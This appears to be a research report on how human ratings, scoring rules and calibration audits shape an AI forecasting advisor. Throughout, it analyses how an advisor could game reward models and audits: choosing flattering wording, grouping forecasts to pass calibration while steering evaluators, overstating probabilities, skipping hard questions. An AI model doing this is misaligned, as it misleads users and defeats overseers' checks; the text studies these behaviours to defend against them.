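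AI summaries have produced a larger effect, but in an experiment with less control over content. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading an original review. The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive. Summaries also leave out facts.

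Those cases were not typical. An earlier version of the research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), measured how four models changed the tone of 1,000 Amazon reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buying. The 32-point gap reflects drastic changes of tone, so it is a poor estimate of the average effect of AI summaries.

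A small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) controlled more closely for meaning. Fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of equivalent requests to an AI. The ratings differed significantly within one pair but not the other. The survey included too few people and pairs to show how common such differences are in real training data.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

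Developers also compete publicly for human approval. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, has collected more than three million votes, which it uses to rate and rank models.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard. It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had openly labeled the version experimental, but that many users assumed it was the public release. They soon noticed that the public model didn't give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers.

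LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public model to the leaderboard and changed its policies. It said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reported that the public model then ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

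The case shows that a company had a reason to tune a model for votes and that the tuned version did well. It doesn't show how many votes the style gained, because the two versions may have differed in other ways and nobody tested the same answers in different styles. The votes also don't measure accuracy. LMArena can statistically adjust its ratings for style, as a later section explains.

### The missing experiment

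There is direct evidence for several separate links in the argument. People give higher ratings to forecasts that name the actual outcome, reward models respond to features other than correctness, and selecting replies by predicted human reactions changes real opinions. But no published experiment appears to have trained an AI on ratings of resolved forecasts and measured which outcome it then chose to name, so it is still an inference that such ratings would teach an advisor this choice. Researchers usually judge AI forecasters with computed measures such as calibration, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes, and wording does not affect those measures.

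*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) sets out an experiment in which people see the same AI prediction as an "80% probability of success", as a "20% probability of failure", or in a neutral table. To study how an AI learns from people's reactions, researchers would also have to feed those reactions back into its training.

Researchers could begin with matches that cannot end in a draw and take the probabilities from an outside source. The advisor would write only the sentence, and a program would reject any sentence that changed the probability, so the content would stay fixed. The forecasts should use numbers, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models interpret probability words as meaning higher probabilities than people do. The matches should also take place after the advisor's training data ends, or it might name the winner from memory.

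Evaluators would see two forecasts about different matches, along with the results, and choose the more accurate one. Both forecasts would give the favorite the same chance, but one would name the favorite and the other the underdog. The favorite would have won both matches or lost both. Using different matches makes it less obvious that the forecasts are equally good. If people prefer the wording that names a 70% favorite in 56.4% of comparisons, as in the earlier illustration, about 480 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual significance threshold. Training a reward model would take many more comparisons.

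The advisor should start by naming the favorite about half the time, because an advisor that nearly always names it has little room to change. The researchers would then train some copies of the advisor on a reward model fitted to the evaluators' choices. They would train the control copies on a second reward model, fitted to the same choices after a program had reworded a random half of the forecasts. The rewording breaks the link between wording and approval but leaves the questions and evaluators unchanged. Each group needs several training runs, because a single run can drift toward one phrase by chance.

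If models learn framing from ratings, copies trained on the real choices should name the favorite more often than the control copies when they forecast new matches. The difference should grow with the favorite's chance of winning and disappear when the teams are evenly matched. If both groups of copies change equally, the cause is something other than the evaluators' preference. New evaluators should then rate the forecasts to check that the learned wording raises people's approval as well as the reward model's score.

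Another group of copies could choose both the probabilities and the words. Comparing their Brier scores before and after training would show whether training on the same ratings also makes an advisor less accurate, as the persuasion experiments suggest it might.

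## Replacing ratings with scoring rules and calibration audits

A developer can avoid rewarding an advisor for its wording by removing human raters from the reward calculation. Once a forecast's result is known, a program can compute the reward from that result and the stated probability.

### Why the Brier score ignores wording

As the football example showed, naming the opposite outcome leaves the Brier score, (p − x)², unchanged, because it replaces p with 1 − p and x with 1 − x:

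((1 − p) − (1 − x))² = (x − p)² = (p − x)²

The two wordings get the same score whatever the result, not just on average. An advisor therefore can't gain by rewording only some of its forecasts, or by rewording them after the results are known.

When the Brier score is the whole reward, two wordings of the same forecast earn the same reward, so training creates no incentive to prefer either one.

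Adding an accuracy bonus to human ratings leaves the advisor's gain from wording unchanged, because both wordings earn the same bonus. In the earlier illustration, their ratings differed by 0.26, and training at β = 5 led the advisor to name a 70% favorite 78% of the time. It would still do so with a bonus of any size. If the developer instead averaged the rating and the accuracy reward with equal weight, the difference would shrink to 0.13 and the share to 65%, but removing the gain entirely would require dropping the ratings.

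### Why honest probabilities earn the best score

The new reward should not encourage advisors to state probabilities they don't believe, either. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything else gives them a worse expected score.

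Suppose an advisor believes that an event has probability q but states p. Its expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the advisor states, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. An advisor that thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.22 if it says 80% and 0.30 if it says 100%. Lower scores are better, so it should say 70%.

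A scoring rule can ignore wording without being proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and x instead of its square, it is still the same for both wordings. But an advisor that believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

A proper rule can also reward wording if a program applies it to whichever event the forecast names. Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty produces a proper rule, whose penalty is the loss to somebody who acts on the forecast. Suppose a program bets on the named event whenever its stated probability is at least 60%. The penalty is 0.6 if the program bets and the event doesn't happen, and 0.4 if it doesn't bet and the event happens. Betting is better exactly when the event's true probability is above 60%, so an advisor can't do better than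 state its real belief about that event.

Now suppose A is a 70% favorite. The forecast "70% chance A wins" triggers a bet that loses 30% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.18. The equivalent forecast "30% chance A loses" triggers no bet and misses A's defeat 30% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.12. The advisor would learn to state the favorite's chance of losing instead of its chance of winning. The developer can prevent this by always applying the rule to the same event, such as a win for A, and converting the forecast first if necessary.

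Even the Brier score gives only weak protection if the advisor has something else to gain. Misstating a probability by five percentage points adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the advisor's expected penalty. If an evaluator acts on any forecast of at least 60%, and the advisor believes the probability is 57%, stating 60% adds 0.0009. An advisor that also earns something when people act on its forecasts may gain much more than that by overstating the probability. The score therefore has to be the advisor's whole reward, or its penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the other gains.

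### A calibration audit that depends on wording

Users can't tell from an average Brier score whether to trust the advisor's stated percentages, so developers may want to audit calibration as well. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an auditor groups forecasts by their stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and how often the events happened, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

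Suppose an advisor gives outcome A a 70% chance in 100 forecasts, and A occurs in 60 of them. In another 100 forecasts it gives outcome B a 70% chance, and B occurs in 80. Of the 200 forecasts of 70%, 140 come true, so the advisor looks perfectly calibrated. If the advisor words the second set as "30% chance of not B", the audit splits the forecasts into two groups. The events in the 70% group happen 60% of the time, and those in the 30% group happen 20% of the time. Both gaps are ten points, so the calibration error is 0.10.

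The Brier score is 0.21 either way. To see what has changed, one can split the score into two parts. If group k contains a share w of all forecasts, states probability p and has an observed frequency q, then

Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² + sum of w × q(1 − q)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the Brier score into two parts by applying to each group of forecasts the same algebra that proves the score is proper. The first part measures calibration. The second, which Foster and Hart call refinement, is smaller when the groups separate likely events from unlikely ones.

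| Wording of the B forecasts | Calibration error | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "70% chance of B" | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| "30% chance of not B" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The advisor's forecasts were too high for A and too low for B, and these errors cancel out in the first wording. An advisor rewarded for low calibration error would learn to use that wording, even without human ratings.

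Wording can also hide complete ignorance. Suppose home teams win 60% of matches, and an advisor that doesn't know this tosses a coin before every match to choose a team X, then says "50% chance X wins". The named team will win about half the time whatever the home advantage, so the advisor will look calibrated. If the auditor always asks about the home team, the advisor will still say 50% but the home team will win 60% of the time, a calibration error of 0.10.

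The auditor can remedy this by fixing in advance which event counts as 1 and having a program convert every forecast to that event. Machine-learning practice already includes such a step. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines the two-outcome calibration error after choosing one class as "positive". The advisor can still word its answers to users in terms of either outcome, and whether to restrict that as well is a separate question.

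A fixed coding stops the advisor from choosing the wording that suits it, but the auditor's choice of coding still affects the result. Coding A and B as 1 gives an error of zero, and coding A and "not B" as 1 gives 0.10. Counting every forecast twice, once for the event and once for its opposite, would remove that choice, but the errors on A and B would then always cancel, and forecasts of 50% would always look perfectly calibrated. It is better to audit different kinds of question separately. Foster and Hart prove that the split of the Brier score still holds for groups finer than the stated probabilities. With A and B in separate groups, the calibration error is 0.10 under every coding.

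### When worse forecasts look better calibrated

Even when the event is fixed, a calibration audit isn't a good source of reward. Suppose the true chance of a home win is different for every match, spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and an honest advisor states each one exactly. Each group of identical forecasts then contains a single match, so the home team's win rate in each group is either 0% or 100%, and the calibration error is at least one third. Over many matches, an advisor that always says 50% has an error close to zero.

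*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses this example and shows that wider groups or smoother measures don't solve the problem. Under every previously known calibration measure, replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the error and often reduces it.

Their alternative splits the forecasts at a random cutoff between 0 and 1. The auditor adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each part and squares each total. The measure is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all cutoffs and divided by the square of the number of forecasts. When an auditor judges a batch of independent events together, honest forecasts have the lowest expected error. But the measure still depends on wording. For the forecasts of A and B, it is 0 in the first wording and 0.008 in the second, so the auditor needs to fix which event is forecast.

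The problem is harder when the advisor sees each result before making its next forecast. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence of fair coin tosses followed by equally long runs of certain failures and certain successes. Suppose each part has 100 events and the coin lands heads 55 times. An honest advisor says 50%, then 0%, then 100%, and has a calibration error of about 0.017 because of the five extra heads. A strategic advisor also says 50% for ten of the certain failures. It has now said 50% for 110 events, of which 55 happened, so its calibration error is zero. But its Brier score worsens from 0.083 to 0.092, so a developer who rewarded low Brier scores would not encourage this.

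Gokul and colleagues prove that any measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run leaves some incentive to misreport, because there is some sequence of events in which an advisor gains by doing so. They also construct measures that make the possible gain tiny as the sequence grows, partly by adding a small amount of squared error (the Brier score).

An auditor who takes the worst result across all proper scoring rules as a safeguard can also reward dishonesty, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025). Honesty is optimal under each rule separately, but not always under the worst case over all of them. The developer should therefore choose one proper rule and announce it beforehand.

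### How a tolerance becomes room for influence

Some developers may reward an advisor for how often people act on its advice, for example, and use a calibration audit only as a limit. To see how much influence the audit still allows, suppose half of all investments have an 80% chance of success and half have a 20% chance. The advisor knows which are which and gains whenever an evaluator invests. The evaluator takes audited forecasts at face value. They gain 2 points from a success and lose 3 from a failure, so they invest if the stated chance is at least 60%.

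Suppose half of the investments are good, with an 80% chance of success, and half are bad, with a 20% chance. An honest advisor persuades the evaluator to invest half the time. But an advisor can instead say "60%" for all the good investments and half of the bad ones, and "20%" for the rest. Its calibration is still perfect, because the investments it calls 60% succeed 60% of the time, but the evaluator now invests 75% of the time.

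*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that this is the general pattern. Over a long period, an informed advisor can pass a calibration test by grouping events with different probabilities and forecasting the group's average for each. If the penalty for failing is large enough, the advisor's best payoff is the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, where the sender commits to a signaling scheme, so the test can replace the commitment. In one application, an online platform may prefer vague forecasts to precise ones because vague forecasts keep users on the platform longer, which earns it more.

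In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study what the advisor gains if the auditor tolerates a small calibration error. In the investment example, this tolerance lets the advisor say "60%" about more of the bad investments.

| Advisor's strategy | Share of cases in which the evaluator invests | Evaluator's average gain | Advisor's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 50% | +0.50 | 0.16 |
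| Best strategy with no calibration error | 75% | 0 | 0.22 |
| Best strategy with an error of 0.05 | 87.5% | −0.25 | 0.24 |
| Best strategy with an error of 0.10 | 100% | −0.50 | 0.26 |

Each extra 0.01 of tolerance lets the advisor win over the evaluator in another 2.5% of cases. With a tolerance of 0.10, it can assign every investment a probability of 60%, giving the evaluator no information. The Brier score gets worse with each increase in tolerance, including the first, which the calibration audit cannot detect.

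In this example the advisor has only one goal, so it only overstates. Feng and Tang prove a more general result for an advisor whose payoff depends only on how people respond to the stated probability, when the auditor measures the average absolute error. The advisor can maximize its payoff by overstating probabilities above an upper threshold, understating those below a lower one, and reporting those in between accurately. Because the audit limits its total error, it distorts the probabilities where each point of distortion raises its payoff the most.

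An advisor that gained from sounding decisive in either direction would make forecasts that are too extreme at both ends. Ratings of informativeness could create this incentive, since the students in Nakamura and Kimura's study found extreme probabilities more informative than moderate ones. But the pattern isn't good evidence that an advisor is trying to influence anyone, because neural networks often produce it anyway, as Feng and Tang note. They suggest that their theory may explain this if the advisor's payoff is replaced with the network's training objective, although their proof doesn't cover every such objective.

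The auditor cannot set the tolerance to zero, because luck affects honest advisors too. Even if every forecast is right, the observed frequency will typically miss by two or three percentage points over 200 forecasts of 70%, and by about a quarter of a point over 20,000. A sensible tolerance therefore shrinks as results accumulate, but slowly enough that an honest advisor seldom fails. Jain and Perchet assume a tolerance of this kind. Feng and Tang construct a case in which allowing some tolerance also helps the evaluator, because the advisor gives more useful forecasts than it would if perfect calibration were required.

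### Passing the test without knowing anything

An advisor can pass a calibration audit without knowing anything about the events, including how often they happen. The forecaster in Dawid's example had to know the long-run frequency of rain in order to quote it every day.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that even this knowledge isn't necessary. A forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can get as close as desired to perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent who could predict the forecasts could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

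*Calibration*, a later paper by the same pair (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. It treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the weather and the forecaster tries to keep the calibration error low. If the forecaster knew the odds Nature was using, they could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to, say, the nearest percentage point. So the forecaster has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that works against all of them. To use it, the forecaster needs to know only past forecasts and results.

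Forecasters can also manipulate stricter tests, such as those that check calibration separately on even days or on days after rain. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) lists a series of papers showing this. Alvaro Sandroni proved the broadest result that Foster and Vohra describe. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then an ignorant forecaster can be just as sure of passing it.

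A calibration audit is therefore useful mainly when an advisor fails it, since a clear failure shows that users shouldn't take the percentages at face value. Passing shows only that the percentages matched the frequencies, and someone who just looked up the averages could pass too.

A Brier score alone can't show that an advisor is good either, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are. A score of 0.21 would be excellent for matches that are nearly even and terrible for matches with 95% favorites. Proper scores are good for comparing forecasters, as Foster and Vohra point out, so an auditor should compare the advisor's score with that of a rival or a simple baseline on the same questions. Foster and Vohra also describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart that groups events by the other forecasters' predictions and checks each forecaster's calibration within each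 group. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, because the result depends on what the others predict.

These theorems limit what tests can prove, but the strategies behind them may be impractical. For example, Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task for which no efficient method is known. However, an AI advisor can look calibrated without an elaborate strategy if it can quote the usual success rate for each kind of question.

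### Where scores cannot replace ratings

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. If a user asks whether a new pension rule will reduce poverty in 2045, a developer who wants to train the advisor this year can't wait for the answer. The developer could score the questions that resolve quickly and use human ratings for the rest, but the advisor could still gain from wording on the rated questions, and the ratings would favor answers that match the evaluator's existing opinion. Training only on questions that resolve quickly avoids this, but nobody can check whether honest habits carry over to slower questions until those resolve.

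Scores also depend on which questions the advisor answers. In the earlier season of matches, the advisor improved its average Brier score by refusing to forecast the close ones. A developer can remove that incentive by giving every refusal a score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. An honest forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is never above 0.25, so the advisor can't expect to gain by refusing. Refusing the close matches would then raise its season average from 0.144 to 0.149, which is a worse score.

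Scoring forecasts works only if someone other than the advisor chooses the questions. Chatbot users often ask vague questions, and the advisor may be able to answer an easier version. If a user asks whether a company is in trouble, the advisor could forecast whether the company will go bankrupt this month, which is easy to get right because it almost never happens.

Much advice, such as "take the job" or "see a lawyer first", contains no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. A developer could require the advisor to add a forecast, such as the chance that the user will still be in the job after a year, but staying in a job doesn't mean it was right to take it. If the advisor says only that something is "likely", somebody has to decide which probability the word stands for before a program can score it.

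Even when an advisor states a probability, the score doesn't cover the text around it. An advisor could state an honest 70% and surround it with reassurance that makes it sound like 95%. The score would be the same, but the user might make a different decision.

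## Rules on wording, corrected ratings and competing advisors

A developer who must keep using human ratings can stop the advisor from choosing the words that raters see, or correct the ratings afterwards for the effect of the wording.

### Taking the choice of words away

If every question names an event, such as "What is the chance that A wins?", and the advisor can answer only with a number, it can't choose between naming a win and naming a defeat. Evaluators may still mark forecasts down when A loses, but they will do so for every advisor that answered the question. Whoever writes the questions now chooses the framing, and should usually name the outcome that people need to be warned about. The advisor in the market example could describe its forty risky days as an "80% chance of no crash". If it is asked for the chance of a crash, it has to answer 20% on those days and 0.2% on the rest.

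This rule is easy to apply in a forecasting tournament, where the organizers write the questions anyway. Chatbot users rarely ask about one well-defined event, so a program would have to turn "Who will win?" into such a question. The rule also covers only the number. An advisor that may explain its forecast can say "70%", write three sentences about how A might lose, and then cite them if A does lose.

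A forecast that shows both wordings, as in "70% chance A wins, 30% chance A loses", always names the actual outcome once. In Yeung's Experiment 6, seeing the second wording narrowed the rating gap but didn't close it. Nobody seems to have tested showing both from the start. The advisor could still gain from the order of the two statements or from putting one in bold, so a program should set the layout. The extra length is trivial with two outcomes, but a forecast for an election with twelve candidates would need a table.

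Alternatively, the advisor could supply only the probability, and a program could write the sentence and toss a coin to decide which outcome to name. On Yeung's averages, a calibrated forecast that a proposal has a 70% chance of passing would then have an expected rating of 4.36, halfway between the figures for the two wordings, and the advisor couldn't move it toward either figure. Randomizing also lets the developer measure the raters' bias, because apart from wording, the two sets of forecasts differ only by chance. Raters who know that the wording is random have no reason to treat it as a hint.

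The coin doesn't remove the bias from the ratings, though. A reward model that sees the randomized sentences along with the results will learn very accurately that raters prefer congruent wording. If it later scores sentences the advisor wrote itself, the advisor will again have an incentive to use congruent wording. The developer therefore has to give the reward model every forecast in one fixed form, in both training and use.

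Some of the program's sentences will sound odd. An honest forecaster's choice of words can also carry information, for example that an underdog's chances have been rising, and choosing the wording by coin flip loses that information. A template is enough for a bare probability, but longer answers would probably need another language model to reword them, and that model might also change their content.

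### Standard vocabularies

Organizations that forecast in words have tried to give those words fixed meanings. For US intelligence analysts, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) does this in directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which lists seven terms: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts may instead use a matching set of terms such as "improbable", but ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the two sets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar scale with overlapping ranges. Its "likely" means more than 66% and its "very likely" more than 90%, so a 95% chance is both.

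Readers don't reliably understand such terms as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked 1,202 people a similar question about NATO's five-term scale, on which "likely" means 60–90%. The table shows how much people's ranges overlapped with the official ones.

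| What readers saw | ICD 203 (Wintle and colleagues) | NATO scale (Mandel and Irwin) |
|---|---|---|
| Word, with no numbers anywhere | 32% | 33% |
| Word, with a separate table of numbers | 39% | 40% |
| Word with the numbers beside it | 66% | 72% |
| Numbers alone | not tested | 75% |

The two studies calculated overlap slightly differently, so only comparisons within a column are exact. A separate table helped little, partly because many people ignored it. In the ICD 203 experiment, only 47% of those who could open the table with a click did. On the NATO scale, median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50% when people saw only the word. Adding the word to the numbers had no detectable benefit.

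Results for the IPCC scale are worse. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, people's best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with the word alone and 30% with numbers beside it. The equivalent figures for ICD 203 were 59% and 82%. The IPCC scale's overlapping ranges may explain some of the difference. The problem also occurs in other languages. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, studied samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, and according to Mandel and Irwin, putting numbers beside the words helped in those samples too.

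A standard vocabulary stops an advisor from inventing vague phrases, but the advisor can still choose which outcome to name. The ICD 203 ranges are symmetrical around 50%, so an analyst who gives A a 30% chance can write either "A is unlikely to win" or "A is likely to lose", and ODNI has no rule for choosing. This choice matters less with words than with numbers, because both sentences point toward A's defeat. A phrase like "a small chance", which would point toward A winning, isn't on the ICD 203 list.

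The ranges leave an advisor more room to mislead. Participants in the ICD 203 experiment took "likely" to mean 73% on average, so an advisor that believed an outcome had a 56% chance could use the word correctly and still sound much more confident than it was. Putting its exact number beside the word would prevent this, but a phrase like "30% chance A wins" would again point the evaluator toward the less likely outcome.

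Negative terms also seem harder to interpret. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzed data on the IPCC terms and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse. In the ICD 203 data, estimates for "unlikely" varied more than those for "likely". A rule to use only positive terms would also remove the advisor's choice of which outcome to name, since it would always have to name the likelier one. But the rule would turn every warning of a rare disaster into a statement that the disaster is "very likely" not to happen.

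Switching to numbers can make a recommendation less clear. In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, people found that numbers conveyed a probability more clearly than a recommendation, while words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, at least when the probability was low. Collins and Mandel advise using numbers for forecasts and giving recommendations separately, with reasons. A rater could then judge the recommendation on its reasons instead of inferring one from the choice of phrase.

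Human forecasters don't always follow these standards. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that IPCC authors applied their scale inconsistently, and according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, the ICD 203 scale is restrictive and analysts seldom consult it. An AI advisor can be held to the rule more strictly, because a program can reject any answer that breaks it. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That rule would be useful for AI advisors too, because an advisor limited to a fixed vocabulary or a fixed wording can still choose to answer only the easy questions.

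### Subtracting the effect of style

When developers can't control the wording, they can try to estimate its effect on the ratings and subtract that effect. LMArena, now Arena.ai, calls its version of this style control and has made it the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, give a recent example. Ten AI agents each spent six days training the same base model into an assistant. People then compared pairs of anonymous answers, including some from NVIDIA Instruct, the version that NVIDIA had trained itself. Each agent next received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The ratings came from this formula:

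chance that A beats B = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ · z)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and r_A and r_B are the two models' ratings. z lists the answers' differences in length, headers, list items and bold text, and γ measures how strongly voters respond to each difference. For each feature f, the difference is (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), which the researchers then standardized. On the published scale, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning when the answers have the same style. Setting γ to zero gives the ratings without style control.

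| Model | First round, no control | First round, style control | Second round, no control | Second round, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,182 | 1,094 | 1,134 | 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 | 1,041 | 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | 1,053 | 1,019 |

Style control closes NVIDIA Instruct's lead over the Astra-trained model in both rounds. The case for some correction is strong, because the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. But the size of the correction depends on the voters and the answers, so a developer can't safely reuse coefficients from another leaderboard. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in the first round, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.39 in the second. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero.

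The regression also can't separate voters' preference for long answers from their preference for complete ones. If better answers tend to be longer, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens in the first round to 508 in the second. Its gap to NVIDIA Instruct narrowed by 305 points without style control but by only 172 with it, so the method in effect attributes the other 133 points to style. Some of those points probably reflect real improvement, since many of the early answers were very short.

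A developer could add congruence to the formula, with a value of 1 if only A named the actual outcome, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier illustration, where 65.9% of raters preferred the congruent wording, the coefficient would be 0.66. But the same problem arises here, and it is worse. Suppose raters have no framing bias and prefer whichever forecast gave the actual outcome a higher probability. If both advisors always name the favorite, the better one will name the actual outcome more often, because its favorites win more often. The regression would then give congruence a positive coefficient, so the correction would penalize the better advisor for being right.

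Including the probability that each forecast gave the actual outcome would help. But when advisors always name the favorite, this probability is above 50% exactly when the forecast is congruent, so the effects of probability and wording are hard to separate. Randomizing the wording removes this correlation, and the coefficient then measures only the wording's effect. Even then, the correction covers only the features in the formula, so an advisor can still gain from others, such as a warmer tone.

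### Choosing and checking raters

Choosing raters who are good with numbers might reduce the bias at its source. In Yeung's experiment with two analysts, people who picked the better forecaster scored higher on a numeracy test. More numerate people also understood the official probability terms better, with a correlation of 0.25 in the ICD 203 experiment and 0.18 to 0.24 on the NATO scale. These links are modest, and the ICD 203 and NATO studies measured how people read forecasts, not how they rated them. Selecting for numeracy could also leave out the people who most resemble the advisor's users.

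Checking that raters pay attention isn't enough to rule out bias. Huang and colleagues threw out votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, and voters passed 261 of 269 attention checks across the two rounds. The remaining votes still strongly favored longer answers. Checking whether raters agree with each other doesn't rule out bias either, because raters who share a bias will agree.

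The developer could check for the bias more directly by mixing pairs of equivalent forecasts, about matches that had the same result, into the raters' ordinary work. A rater who regularly preferred the congruent forecast could receive training on computing a Brier score, and the developer could use new pairs to check whether the training had worked. No study appears to have tested such training. The check would require many pairs per rater, for the same reason that an advisor can't quickly learn one person's bias, so it would be more practical for testing a training course than for screening individuals.

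Raters' working conditions may also affect their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress or distress during the work can shift what people prefer, and that raters who move between labeling harmful material and ranking answers may carry strain from one task to the other. This is still a hypothesis, though the paper includes a plan for testing it. Datasets of ratings often include the time of each judgment, but they usually lack other information needed for the test, such as how long the rater had been working, what they had just seen or whether they had taken a break. With such records, an auditor could test whether the preference for congruent wording grows over a shift. Keeping these records would reduce raters' privacy, and an employer could misuse them.

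### Changing the reward

Shapira and colleagues leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. For sycophancy, they subtract a penalty from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its other answers, and β is the optimization pressure, as before. If training would have made agreement more common, this penalty keeps it at its starting rate. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the corrected model is provably the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. In that sense, the correction removes as little as possible of what the model learned from ratings.

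The formula also applies to frames, with naming the likelier outcome in place of agreement. If the answers are otherwise the same, the penalty equals the reward gap, which was 0.26 for a 70% favorite in the earlier illustration, and the wording's share stays at 50%. If the advisor words its track record after the results are known, the penalty on congruent wording would be 0.66.

Setting a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of work, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that keeps agreement from rising on average. A single penalty works poorly for frames because the reward gap depends on how strong the favorite is. With a penalty of 0.26 throughout and β = 5, the advisor would name 60% favorites only 34% of the time and 90% favorites 79% of the time. The developer should instead make the penalty depend on the stated probability.

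The penalty needs a reliable way to detect the trait. This is easy when the trait is which outcome a numerical forecast names, but hard for sycophancy, because a model can endorse a belief without saying so and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers derived their correction theoretically and didn't test it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

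Paired wordings would avoid estimating a penalty. Whenever the advisor writes "70% chance A wins", a program also writes "30% chance A loses", the reward model scores both, and the advisor receives the average. Both wordings then earn the same reward at every probability and every level of optimization pressure. This takes twice as many calls to the reward model. A developer could instead train the reward model to score equivalent wordings alike, but this worked only partly for paraphrases in *reWordBench*.

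Neither method changes the advisor's initial habits, so an advisor that named the favorite 90% of the time before training will go on doing so. Neither method corrects other flaws in the ratings, either. In Yeung's Experiment 4, giving the actual outcome 40 more percentage points seemed to raise ratings by about 1.5 points. If that relationship is a straight line, ratings work like the absolute-error penalty from the previous section, which rewards false certainty. An advisor that believed an outcome was 70% likely would gain about 0.45 points on average by saying 100%, even if wording had no effect. Two data points can't establish a straight line, but a developer who equalizes the wordings should check whether the stated probabilities become more extreme.

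### When rival advisors reveal more

A competing advisor can sometimes supply information that another advisor leaves out. Suppose half of all investments succeed, and an evaluator gains 2 points from a success and loses 3 from a failure. The evaluator therefore invests when they believe the chance of success is at least 60%. An advisor that gains from every investment will recommend all the good ones and two thirds of the bad ones. The evaluator then invests 83% of the time and gains nothing on average.

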